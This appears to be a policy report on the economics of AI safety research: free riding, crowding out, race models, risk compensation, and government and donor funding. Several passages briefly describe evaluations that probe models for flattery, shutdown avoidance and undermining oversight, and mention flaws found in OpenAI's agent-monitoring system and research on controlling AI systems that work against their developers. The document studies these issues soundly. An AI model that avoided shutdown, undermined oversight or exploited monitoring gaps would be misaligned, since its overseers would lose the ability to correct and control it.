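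Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaces many human judgements about harmful answers with those of an AI model, based on a written list of principles. It makes safety training cheaper and easier to adjust. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, developers have refined RLHF and its descendants extensively and still rely on them. A developer could publish its method without its data, and so keep an advantage from the human preferences it had collected.

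Publishing can bring other private benefits. Researchers who want their work to be read may prefer an employer that lets them publish, and good research can improve a company's reputation with customers and officials. A developer whose testing method becomes the basis of a regulation will already have staff who know how to use it. These benefits give developers more reason to do safety research, but they depend on who notices the work rather than how much harm it prevents. An impressive demonstration may attract more recruits than a tedious method that does more to prevent a catastrophe.

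A developer can also recover some of its costs from business customers. In Tsoy's model of ordinary errors, a provider decides how much safety data to collect for its language model, then bargains over fees with the firms that build products on it. The provider's data makes every firm's product safer. Each firm can add its own training before competing for customers, but the data it uses helps only that firm.

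The provider pays for its data before it negotiates fees with the firms, and the fees return only part of what the data saves them. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider captures half the gain, and quadrupling the data only doubles its usefulness to the firms. The provider then collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the firms still do some training themselves. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more data, but each negotiates its own fee.

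Rivalry already pushes the firms to invest more in training than would suit the industry. When the provider does more, the firms cut their own training by just enough to leave the combined level of safety unchanged. Extra work by the provider makes the products safer only once the firms have no training left to cut.

The model has only one provider, so it cannot show how much safety research rival developers will do. But it shows that a provider can underinvest even when everyone who benefits is a paying customer. Underinvestment should be worse when rivals can copy a published method without paying for it.

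### Research that has no obvious customer

Research into rare disasters does not attract customers the way fixing everyday faults does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes improving established techniques, such as RLHF, from primary research on problems nobody yet knows how to solve. These problems include controlling a useful AI system that may be working against its developer and interpreting the internal workings of a neural network.

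The paper predicts that developers will do too little primary research, because much of the return goes to others. Economists have found that such spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for tangible ones. Spillovers are the standard argument for public grants.

The paper also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When biased AI was added to the examples of safety research, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer answered "much more". The paper takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That is a reasonable guess, but a change in wording can alter answers for many reasons. Experts' belief that there is too little safety research also doesn't show that free riding is the cause.

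One proposed remedy is a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Under the proposal, the government would require each of the few frontier developers to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of cover against specified catastrophes, and would bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, which would push the developers to form a mutual. Their premiums could then pay for joint research.

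Suppose the training method described above cost $600 million to develop. None of the three developers would pay for it alone, since each would gain only $300 million. If a mutual collected $200 million from each developer, each would be $100 million better off. Compulsory membership would prevent any of them from leaving the others to pay.

As an insurer, however, the mutual would have very little reason to do this research. With $2 billion of cover per developer, cutting each one's risk by 0.01 percentage points would save the mutual an expected $200,000 per developer in claims. The members would have to fund the research to protect the much larger sums they could lose themselves. Even then, they would together pay at most $900 million for a method worth $30 billion to the world.

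*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* acknowledges that insurers are unlikely to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on existing products. A single insurer could also have a reason to avoid research that would raise the industry's standards. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so better practice could expose the insurer's other customers to more claims. The paper's author works for a company that insures AI, though he says the company did not fund the research.

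### What developers publish

Companies publish a good deal of influential safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five AI companies with six leading American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received far more citations for research on the safety and reliability of generative AI than any of the universities had.

By number of papers, however, Google DeepMind is far ahead in the comparison, with 969 across all generative AI research, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic, after adjusting for shared authorship. Anthropic's prominence in safety research therefore comes from a small number of widely read papers. Counting papers alone would miss that influence, but citations are also a poor measure of safety, because people cite papers that are useful for building products and papers they disagree with.

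Developers have also released safety tools. In 2023, Meta published Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside its Gemma models. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour. Rivals can use these tools without paying to develop them, but a release does not show that any rival has used them to make its own models safer.

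*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviews papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It includes papers that appear on a company's website or whose first author lists the company as an affiliation. It leaves out unpublished research, as well as results that companies share in other forms, and calls this a potentially significant limitation. A company may keep findings from competitors for commercial reasons, or its staff may not want to write them up as a paper.

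A developer that publishes few safety papers might be free riding, or it might be keeping its research secret or spending its money on security instead. Publication counts don't show which of these is true, what the research cost, or whether a rival would have done it anyway. To detect free riding, researchers would need to know how a developer's spending on a particular problem changed after a competitor published work on it, but developers don't routinely disclose budgets in that detail.

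### Letting a rival deploy first

A developer can also learn about its own system by watching what happens when a rival deploys a similar one. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each have a system that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy its system in the first of two periods, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to deploy it. Tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. If a deployed system proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

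A firm that deploys first with a safe system keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to user data, which helps a firm improve its model, and partly to customers' switching costs.

Suppose the two systems share any flaws, and there is a 25% chance that both are unsafe and a 75% chance that both are safe. A safe system serving the whole market earns $1 billion per period, while an unsafe one costs its owner $4 billion. If both firms deploy at the same time, they split the profit or loss. Deploying an untested system loses $250 million on average in the first period, but a firm may recover this in the second. The table uses these invented figures to show each firm's expected profit over both periods.

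| Who deploys in the first period | First mover keeps 90% of the market; tests catch every unsafe system | First mover keeps 60%; tests catch 85% of unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | $250 million each | $250 million each |
| One firm | $425 million for that firm, $75 million for the other | $200 million for that firm, $300 million for the other |
| Neither firm | $375 million each | $236 million each |

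If the first mover gets a 90% share, each firm does better by deploying immediately, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with $250 million, when they could have had $375 million if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

With a 60% share and weaker tests, each firm does better by waiting to free ride on its rival, whose deployment would reveal whether the waiting firm's own system was safe. As a result, neither deploys in the first period, and each gets $236 million instead of $250 million.

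When tests are perfect, shared flaws strengthen the incentive to deploy early. A lead is valuable in the second period only if both systems are safe, since otherwise the firms will not be competing for customers. The chance that both are safe is 75% in the example, but it would be only 56% if the two systems' flaws were independent. With independent flaws, a firm would no longer gain by deploying before a rival that planned to wait, though it would still deploy early if it expected the rival to do so. Widely shared safety methods could therefore encourage early deployment, because if every developer trains its models in the same way, the models may also fail in the same way.

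Waiting for a rival to deploy reduces the firms' joint profit, but it may be good for the public. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large enough, and the second period does not count for much more than the first, the best outcome is for neither firm to deploy early. Their model assumes that a firm can stop the damage by withdrawing its system. Firms learn nothing useful from a rival's deployment if the first failure is a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Because the model leaves out spending on safety, it explains when firms deploy but not how much research they do.

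The firms in the model keep their test results private. If the firms with weaker tests shared their results, and each test missed flaws independently, the chance of missing an unsafe system would fall from 15% to about 2%. Each of these firms could then expect $364 million from waiting, compared with $236 million if it relied only on its own tests.

### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping people cause harm and trying to avoid being shut down, as well as the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests used simulated situations with some external safeguards turned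 off, so the results did not directly measure how dangerous the finished products were.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. A company testing a competitor's models has an incentive to exaggerate their faults, so Anthropic's favourable findings on two of OpenAI's models make the evaluation more credible.

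OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind and said it would help ensure that developers kept testing their models against new scenarios. Each company got a second opinion from researchers who had designed their tests independently. Both published their findings on 27 August, so other developers could learn from them without taking part. But the companies tested only models they had already released, and by the time the results came out, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5, which it said was much less prone to flattery.

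The exchange is evidence that rivals will share some safety work when each gets something in return. It is weaker evidence about whether they would pay for work that mainly helps others, because both companies used tests they had already developed for themselves.

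## When does safety work by others reduce a developer's own effort?

If a foundation pays for safety research that a developer would otherwise have done itself, the developer can cut its own spending without making its systems less safe. Economists call this crowding out. In the extreme case, each outside dollar replaces a dollar of the developer's, and total spending on safety stays the same.

### A gift and a tax

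Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 to divide between a shared safety project and everything else. It puts a weight of 0.2 on the project and 0.8 on the rest, so it chooses its contribution g to maximise

0.2 × ln(g + O) + 0.8 × ln(100 − g),

where O is what outsiders spend on the same project. The logarithms mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The best contribution is

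g = 20 − 0.8 × O,

or zero if O is above 25.

Suppose a developer would contribute 20 to a safety project without outside funding, but cuts its contribution to 12 when a foundation gives the project 10. The total rises only to 22, and the developer spends the other 8 on whatever else it wants, which may include faster development. The foundation would get the same result by giving the developer 10 in cash with no conditions.

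Now suppose the government taxes the developer 10 and spends the money on the project. With 90 left, the developer cuts its own contribution from 20 to 10, so the project still gets 20 and the developer still has 80 for everything else. It preferred that division before the tax, and the tax has not given it a better option.

Peter Warr proved in 1983 that moving income between contributors does not change the total they contribute. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised this result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). They also found that their model has only one Nash equilibrium, so a government cannot hope for contributors to settle on a better one. If two developers like the one above share a project, each contributes 11.1. If the government moves 5 from one to the other, the poorer developer contributes 6.1 and the richer one 16.1. The total is still 22.2, and each still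 has 88.9 for other things.

The result requires a pure public good that depends only on the sum of contributions. Everyone who pays the tax must contribute both before and after it. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) proves a version in which nobody loses more than they were contributing. A tax of 30 would break this condition, and the total would rise from 20 to 30, because the developer cannot reduce its contribution below zero.

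The gift of 10 increased safety slightly, but only because this developer wants more of everything, including safety, when it has more money. A company that simply compares costs with expected losses would cut its own spending by the full amount of the gift. In the earlier worked example, each developer spent $3.4 billion on its own systems. If a government paid for $1 billion of the same testing, the developer would spend $2.4 billion and the risk would not change. To reach the socially optimal $8.0 billion this way, the government would have to pay the full $8.0 billion.

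### Why crowding out may be incomplete

Taxing people who contribute nothing to pay for safety raises the total, as the gift did, because they have no contributions to cut. Faias and colleagues report Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler's finding that a transfer from non-contributors to a contributor sometimes benefits everyone. Suppose twenty outsiders each pay 1 to the developer with a budget of 100, and it puts 4 of the 20 into the project. Each outsider has paid 1 for 4 more units of the project, so any who value a unit at more than 0.25 gain, even though a unit may be worth far too little for any of them to buy it alone.

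Contributors may care about the act of giving as well as what the gift achieves. The economist James Andreoni called the satisfaction of giving a warm glow. A company's equivalent might be staff who take pride in their research, or a reputation that helps with recruitment. The company gets neither from someone else's paper on the same problem. Suppose the developer splits its weight of 0.2 equally between the total and its own contribution. The table compares its choices with those of the original developer.

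| Source of the outside 10 | Developer cares only about the total | Developer also cares about its own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No outside funding | Contributes 20; total 20 | Contributes 20; total 20 |
| Gift from outsiders | Contributes 12; total 22 | Contributes 16.9; total 26.9 |
| Tax on the developer | Contributes 10; total 20 | Contributes 15; total 25 |

Crowding out also depends on whether the developer could have done the outside work itself. No company can provide an independent check on its own models, however much it spends. If the foundation spends its 10 on work of this kind, with a value separate from that of the developer's project, the developer has no reason to cut its own project. It still contributes 20, so total spending on the two kinds of work is 30.

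Some outside work makes the developer's own research more productive. Suppose academics publish a tool that doubles what each dollar of testing achieves. On the risk curve from the worked example, the developer would cut its spending from $3.4 billion to about $2.0 billion, but the risk from its systems would still fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Outside help can therefore reduce risk even when it leads the developer to spend less on safety. With other risk curves, a better tool could make more testing worthwhile, and the developer would spend more.

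When precautions are complements, as in the earlier example with two developers, safety work by others gives a developer more reason to do its own.

Two further assumptions matter when contributors are large and secretive. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, neutrality fails when contributors consider how their giving changes the relative prices of private goods. A developer large enough to affect chip prices might take that effect into account. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Developers keep much about their safety work private, so theory alone doesn't set an upper limit on crowding out.

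### Work by rivals

A rival's research can displace a developer's own when both want the same result. The developer that would have contributed 20 alone contributed only 11.1 with an equally willing partner, so adding the partner raised the total by just 2.2. A preliminary paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), finds that two firms or states also free ride on each other's safety investments in a model where the risk of disaster depends on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's investments. For plausible weights, disaster becomes more likely as the loser's investment gets more weight, partly because losers tend to be less capable players, who invest less in safety.

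A developer that tests its own unreleased model does work that no rival could do. In the basic model described earlier, such precautions don't change what others spend, and if the danger is high they encourage others to take more care. Shared tools have a mixed effect. When Anthropic released its testing tool Petri, other developers could stop building something similar, but their own tests also became cheaper to run. Competition for researchers may also limit crowding out, because a developer that wants a reputation for safety gets no credit for its rival's papers.

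Displacement is therefore likely to be largest for general research that any company could do, and smallest for work on a particular company's systems. A developer that was doing no general research has none to cut, so it cannot offset a rival's contribution by doing less.

### Work by governments

The effect of government-funded safety research depends partly on whom the government taxes. If general taxation pays for a public safety laboratory, most of the money comes from people who were not funding safety research. A levy on developers comes closer to the neutral case, since they can cut their own safety budgets by the amount of the levy. The compulsory insurance mutual from the previous section would not lead to such cuts for the $600 million training method, because none of the three developers would have paid for that method.

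Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and can require every developer to submit to inspection. Companies can't replicate public testing that relies on this knowledge or authority. But if an official laboratory repeats a test that a developer already runs, the developer may reasonably stop running it. An official test that finds new faults may instead lead the developer to do more safety work, because its engineers have something to fix.

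Safety rules can crowd out a developer's own effort even when the government spends nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it to a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

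Suppose a developer and a second company each earn 1 for every unit of safety in their finished product, and supplying e units costs a company e²/100. These figures are invented and keep the split of revenue fixed. With no regulation, each company supplies 50 units, so the product has 100 and each company makes a profit of 75. If a regulator requires the second company to deliver a product with at least 80 units, the developer can supply nothing, knowing that the law will make the second company supply all 80. The developer's profit then rises from 75 to 80, while the second company's falls from 75 to 16 and the product's safety falls from 100 to 80.

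A minimum of 70 would not have this effect, because the developer would earn only 70 by doing nothing. A minimum above 100 would make the product safer, though the developer would still shift work to its partner. Rules for both companies work better. If the developer must supply 55 units and the finished product must reach 110, each company earns about 80, which is more than either earned with no rules. Laufer and colleagues describe this kind of regulation as a commitment device, because it assures each company that the other will do its part.

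In this model, the backfiring effect occurs in a wide range of settings, provided that without regulation the developer would have invested something in safety and the second company would have made a profit. The model assumes that customers pay for safety, so it fits everyday product faults better than catastrophes. The result is still a reason to be wary of laws that regulate the companies that use AI models but not those that build them.

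### Work by foundations

Foundations usually spend money that would not otherwise have gone into a developer's safety budget, so their gifts can raise total spending on safety. They can still waste much of the money by paying for research that developers were about to do. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) finds that when there are several public goods, voluntary contributions typically produce the wrong mix as well as too little overall. A foundation can correct the mix by funding subjects that developers neglect, and it cannot crowd out developers' spending on subjects where they spend nothing.

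The form of the grant matters too. If the foundation adds 50 cents to every dollar the developer contributes, instead of giving the shared project a fixed 10, the developer still gives 20, the foundation pays the same 10, and the total is 30 instead of 22. Matching works better here because any cut in the developer's contribution also reduces the foundation's. For the company that compares costs with expected losses, the same offer would raise total spending on its systems from $3.4 billion to $3.8 billion, whereas a fixed gift of the same size would not change the total. The foundation would need to check that the developer wasn't relabeling ordinary product work as safety research.

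Training new researchers is another way to make a developer's own work more productive. If a foundation pays for doctoral students whom developers later hire, safety teams become easier to staff. This may save the developers some money, but they cannot use the help without doing safety research themselves. A foundation could also share credit with a developer for a joint programme, to preserve any warm glow the developer gets from taking part.

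### When developers spend the gain on speed

Even if outside safety research doesn't crowd out any of a developer's own, the developer may respond to better safety by becoming willing to build or release more dangerous systems. This is called risk compensation.

Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of its system, with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, or a more powerful version with a 21% chance. The powerful version would earn an extra 150, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 1,000. The extra risk costs it 160 on average, so it releases the cautious version. Then researchers find a way to cut the powerful version's risk to 19%. The extra risk now costs only 140, so the developer switches, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 19%. Further research would have to cut the powerful version's risk below 5% to make the public safer than at the start.

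*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds this pattern in a model of two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of a technology improves by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

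In one numerical case, e is 0.3, one state is ahead, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states wait, and they would use only the weaker version if the second state caught up. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but both would deploy their most powerful versions if they drew level. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore end their restraint and make an eventual disaster more likely. (Where the model allows several outcomes, these figures describe the safest.)

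The pattern occurs only when states have some restraint to give up. Stafford and colleagues prove that it holds for evenly matched states, provided that the weaker technology has a moderate chance of succeeding and is safe enough when its user understands it well. Their calculations suggest that it also holds when one state is ahead. It still holds with more than two states, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. Greater enmity never makes the race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already using the most dangerous versions of their technology.

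*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a related model that leads to a similar conclusion. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that helped build the app, applies the model to companies in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. If companies are limiting performance for safety's sake, a safety breakthrough lets them build more capable systems at the same risk, and competition can cancel the entire safety benefit. If they have already pushed performance about as far as they can afford, they have little room to raise it further, so the breakthrough reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are careless.

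Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would leave the world in more danger than before. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule determines who wins. Reversals happen more easily in the model by Stafford and colleagues, probably in part because states choose among only a few versions, and a slight improvement can make them switch from one to the next. A developer that can adjust its speed gradually may offset only some of the benefit. In the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, faster racing offsets 26–34% of the gain when safety research becomes more productive.

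Stafford and colleagues modelled states but note that technology companies can face similar pressures. For a company, e would be its loss from coming second divided by its loss from a catastrophe. If coming second would halve the company's value and a catastrophe would wipe it out, e is 0.5 for shareholders who care only about money. For a start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost the race, e is close to 1, even though the two outcomes would be very different for the public. Limited liability can therefore make commercial rivals behave like bitter enemies in this model.

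A state that is behind can be particularly dangerous. When enmity is high and it has a reasonable chance of winning with its existing technology, it deploys early and may provoke the leader into taking more risk too. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers some support. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead, though they endangered only themselves by doing so.

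Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work on making less powerful systems safer so that states will prefer them. But if developers are already releasing the most powerful systems they can build, withholding a partial improvement leaves everyone exposed to a risk it would have reduced.

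## Have government and philanthropic programmes displaced developers' safety work?

Donors may give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they did in 2025, and the British government has also increased its spending. If this money replaced developers' own, much of it would go to waste. There is no well-documented case of a developer cutting its safety work because a government or foundation had taken it over. But developers disclose so little about their safety budgets that outsiders could easily miss such a cut.

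### What governments and donors spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and funds research on making them safe. The ministry that oversees it, DSIT (2025), planned a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain the institute's existing work. In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million, half of the £240 million planned for those four years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

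The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists its funding as $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 as $28 million. Congress was still considering that request in June. Some of the increase would pay for work that has little to do with preventing catastrophes, such as promoting American AI abroad.

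The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its giving across all causes in 2025 was over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

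The best overview of other donors is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The table uses the bulletin's figures, many of which are its author's guesses, for every funder except Coefficient, whose own figures are available.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | Over 1,000 | Its own projection |
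| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Estimate: growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from its announced grants and plans |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of its planned range |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 | Mostly estimates; no 2026 figure for two of them |

The total rises from about $500 million to nearly $1.8 billion, though this counts some money twice because funders also give to one another.

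Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants, but this figure covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. The Foundation's better-known pledges are broader still. It expects to invest over $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research over a longer period.

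Developers also fund some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in late 2023. The fund totals a little over $10 million, of which more than $5 million went to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, the developers' industry body, now manages the remaining money.

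### What developers disclose

Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. The pledge does not show how much computing power OpenAI used for this work, and the company disbanded the team responsible for it in May 2024.

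Gan's model assumes that a developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, 50% into making models more capable and 45% into serving customers. No company has published such a breakdown. The closest evidence Gan cites is one developer's 2026 accounts, which imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than paying customers. That figure combines safety research with capability research, so we can learn almost nothing from it about safety.

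Under the 5% assumption, about $3.5 billion of the roughly $70 billion that Anthropic has to pay within a year, mostly for computing, would go to safety research. That is about twice what all the donors in the table expect to give in 2026. If so, donors could not have replaced most of the industry's safety work, though they could still have replaced much of the research on a particular topic.

### Have outside tests replaced developers' own?

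Suppose AISI started testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer then stopped running a similar test. That would be clear evidence of displacement only if outsiders could see which tests the developer ran before and after, and why it stopped. Developers publish many of their test results, but a test may disappear from those reports because it has become too easy for newer models.

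In the best-documented recent case, outside safety work created more work for a developer's engineers rather than displacing it. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the researchers it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards.

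METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so it might have found some of the faults on its own. The review doesn't show whether OpenAI now spends less on looking for faults because it expects outsiders to find them.

In November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This work could hardly replace those tests, because it examines them.

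Goodfire's work is a more plausible case of displacement. Its researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI could hire people to do this. But if it is paying Goodfire the full cost, it has only contracted the work out, and no outside money has replaced its own.

Whether donations displace OpenAI's own spending also depends on whether it would have arranged independent assessments anyway. ITPro attributes the programme to political pressure and notes that OpenAI linked it to its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but also that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. A donor who paid for assessments that OpenAI had to provide to keep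 its promises would partly be saving OpenAI money, but if OpenAI didn't have to provide them, the donation might fund an assessment that otherwise wouldn't happen.

### Have outside programmes taken developers' staff?

Safety funding achieves little if it only moves researchers between employers. Suppose a foundation pays for ten new posts, which go to six people from developers' safety teams and four people new to the field. The number of safety researchers rises by eight if the developers fill four of their six vacancies with other newcomers, but by only four if they fill none.

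Some staff have moved from frontier developers to government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI notes elsewhere that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

Coefficient is openly trying to attract more people from developers. Its Project Tailwind looks for founders of new safety organisations, and Coefficient believes many staff at frontier developers could achieve more by starting their own projects. It also encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Extra money is most likely to bid up pay and move existing researchers between organisations when there is such a shortage.

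Even so, safety research doesn't necessarily lose out when someone leaves a developer for one of these programmes. It gains a researcher if that person had been working on making models more capable, and someone who leaves a safety team may publish work that the developer would have kept secret. Nobody has published figures on who fills the vacancies, so the net effect is unknown.

### Do grants pay for work that developers would have done?

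AISI's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to about 60 research projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the contribution "complements our internal alignment work".

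A company would probably say that whether or not it was true. If OpenAI took the £5.6 million from its existing safety budget, it funded outside research by cutting its own. If the money was new, both could grow. The sum is so small compared with OpenAI's revenue that no one could tell from the company's published finances which of these happened.

The AI Safety Fund raises a similar question because it supports projects on problems that developers also work on. These projects include software for spotting AI agents that secretly work against their users, automated tests for biological risks, and assessments of whether agents could carry out large-scale attacks. But an outside team may get different results, and a method that any developer can use benefits the public more than four private versions of it.

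Philanthropy may also have taken over some safety work that the government would have funded. In February 2026 the British government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer, but AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Meanwhile, Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has also been AISI's chief scientist. Nothing shows that one decision caused the other. AISI still expects to run other academic grant programmes, and the extra £120 million suggests that the government isn't withdrawing.

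### Should donors fund work that helps rich developers?

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit. Few people would now argue that a leading developer needs donations, but donors still fund a lot of research that developers can use for free.

One objection is that developers have the money and a commercial reason to do this work. Redwood is known for research on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its developer. A developer that wants thousands of agents to write its code needs such methods to protect its business. A grant for control research may therefore save the developer money or let it use more powerful agents sooner. The donor could instead have funded work that no company would pay for.

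Supporters can reply that developers with a commercial reason to do some research may still do too little, because much of the benefit goes to others. A non-profit is also more likely than a developer to publish a method that could help competitors.

Timing also matters. Coefficient argues that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. In Gan's model, safety knowledge also does more good when it is gained early, because it lowers the risk for the rest of the period. Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, and a new method would halve it. If a grant produces the method after 12 months and a developer would have produced it after 24, the chance of catastrophe over the two years falls from about 21% to 17%. The grant would then be useful even if the developer cancelled its own project as soon as the method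 came out.

The benefit would shrink if the developer used the saved resources to speed up development. According to Gan, taking computing power for safety from customers does not change when more capable models arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. By the same reasoning, a developer that no longer needed computing power for a safety project could use it to serve customers without speeding up development, but putting it into capability research would bring the danger sooner.

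Donor funding is easiest to justify for independent checks, which developers cannot provide for themselves. For example, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Any of that money spent on investigations is unlikely to displace much of developers' own safety work, but displacement is a stronger concern for any spent on control methods.

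Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads the OpenAI Foundation's resilience work, also argues for independent institutions. He says AI companies already invest substantially in model safety, but the problem requires outside evaluators, public infrastructure and research that helps the whole field. The Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, however, so its grants are not entirely outside money. If it paid for research that OpenAI was about to do, the cost would only move from the company to one of its owners.

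Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI developers increasingly depends on how much those developers are worth. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, though only part of this would go to AI safety. A fall in the developers' value could therefore reduce outside scrutiny just as the developers were looking for costs to cut.

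### Evidence from charities and industrial research

Economists have measured crowding out in settings with better data. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) followed more than 8,000 American charities and found that each extra dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. This was mostly because the charities put less effort into raising money once they had a grant.

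The closest parallel in AI is a safety non-profit that stops looking for other donors after a large grant. Andreoni and Payne show that outside money can reduce total effort even if donors never notice it, because the recipient does less fundraising. This finding applies less directly to developers. A developer that receives free test results might do less testing of its own, but the study cannot show whether it would.

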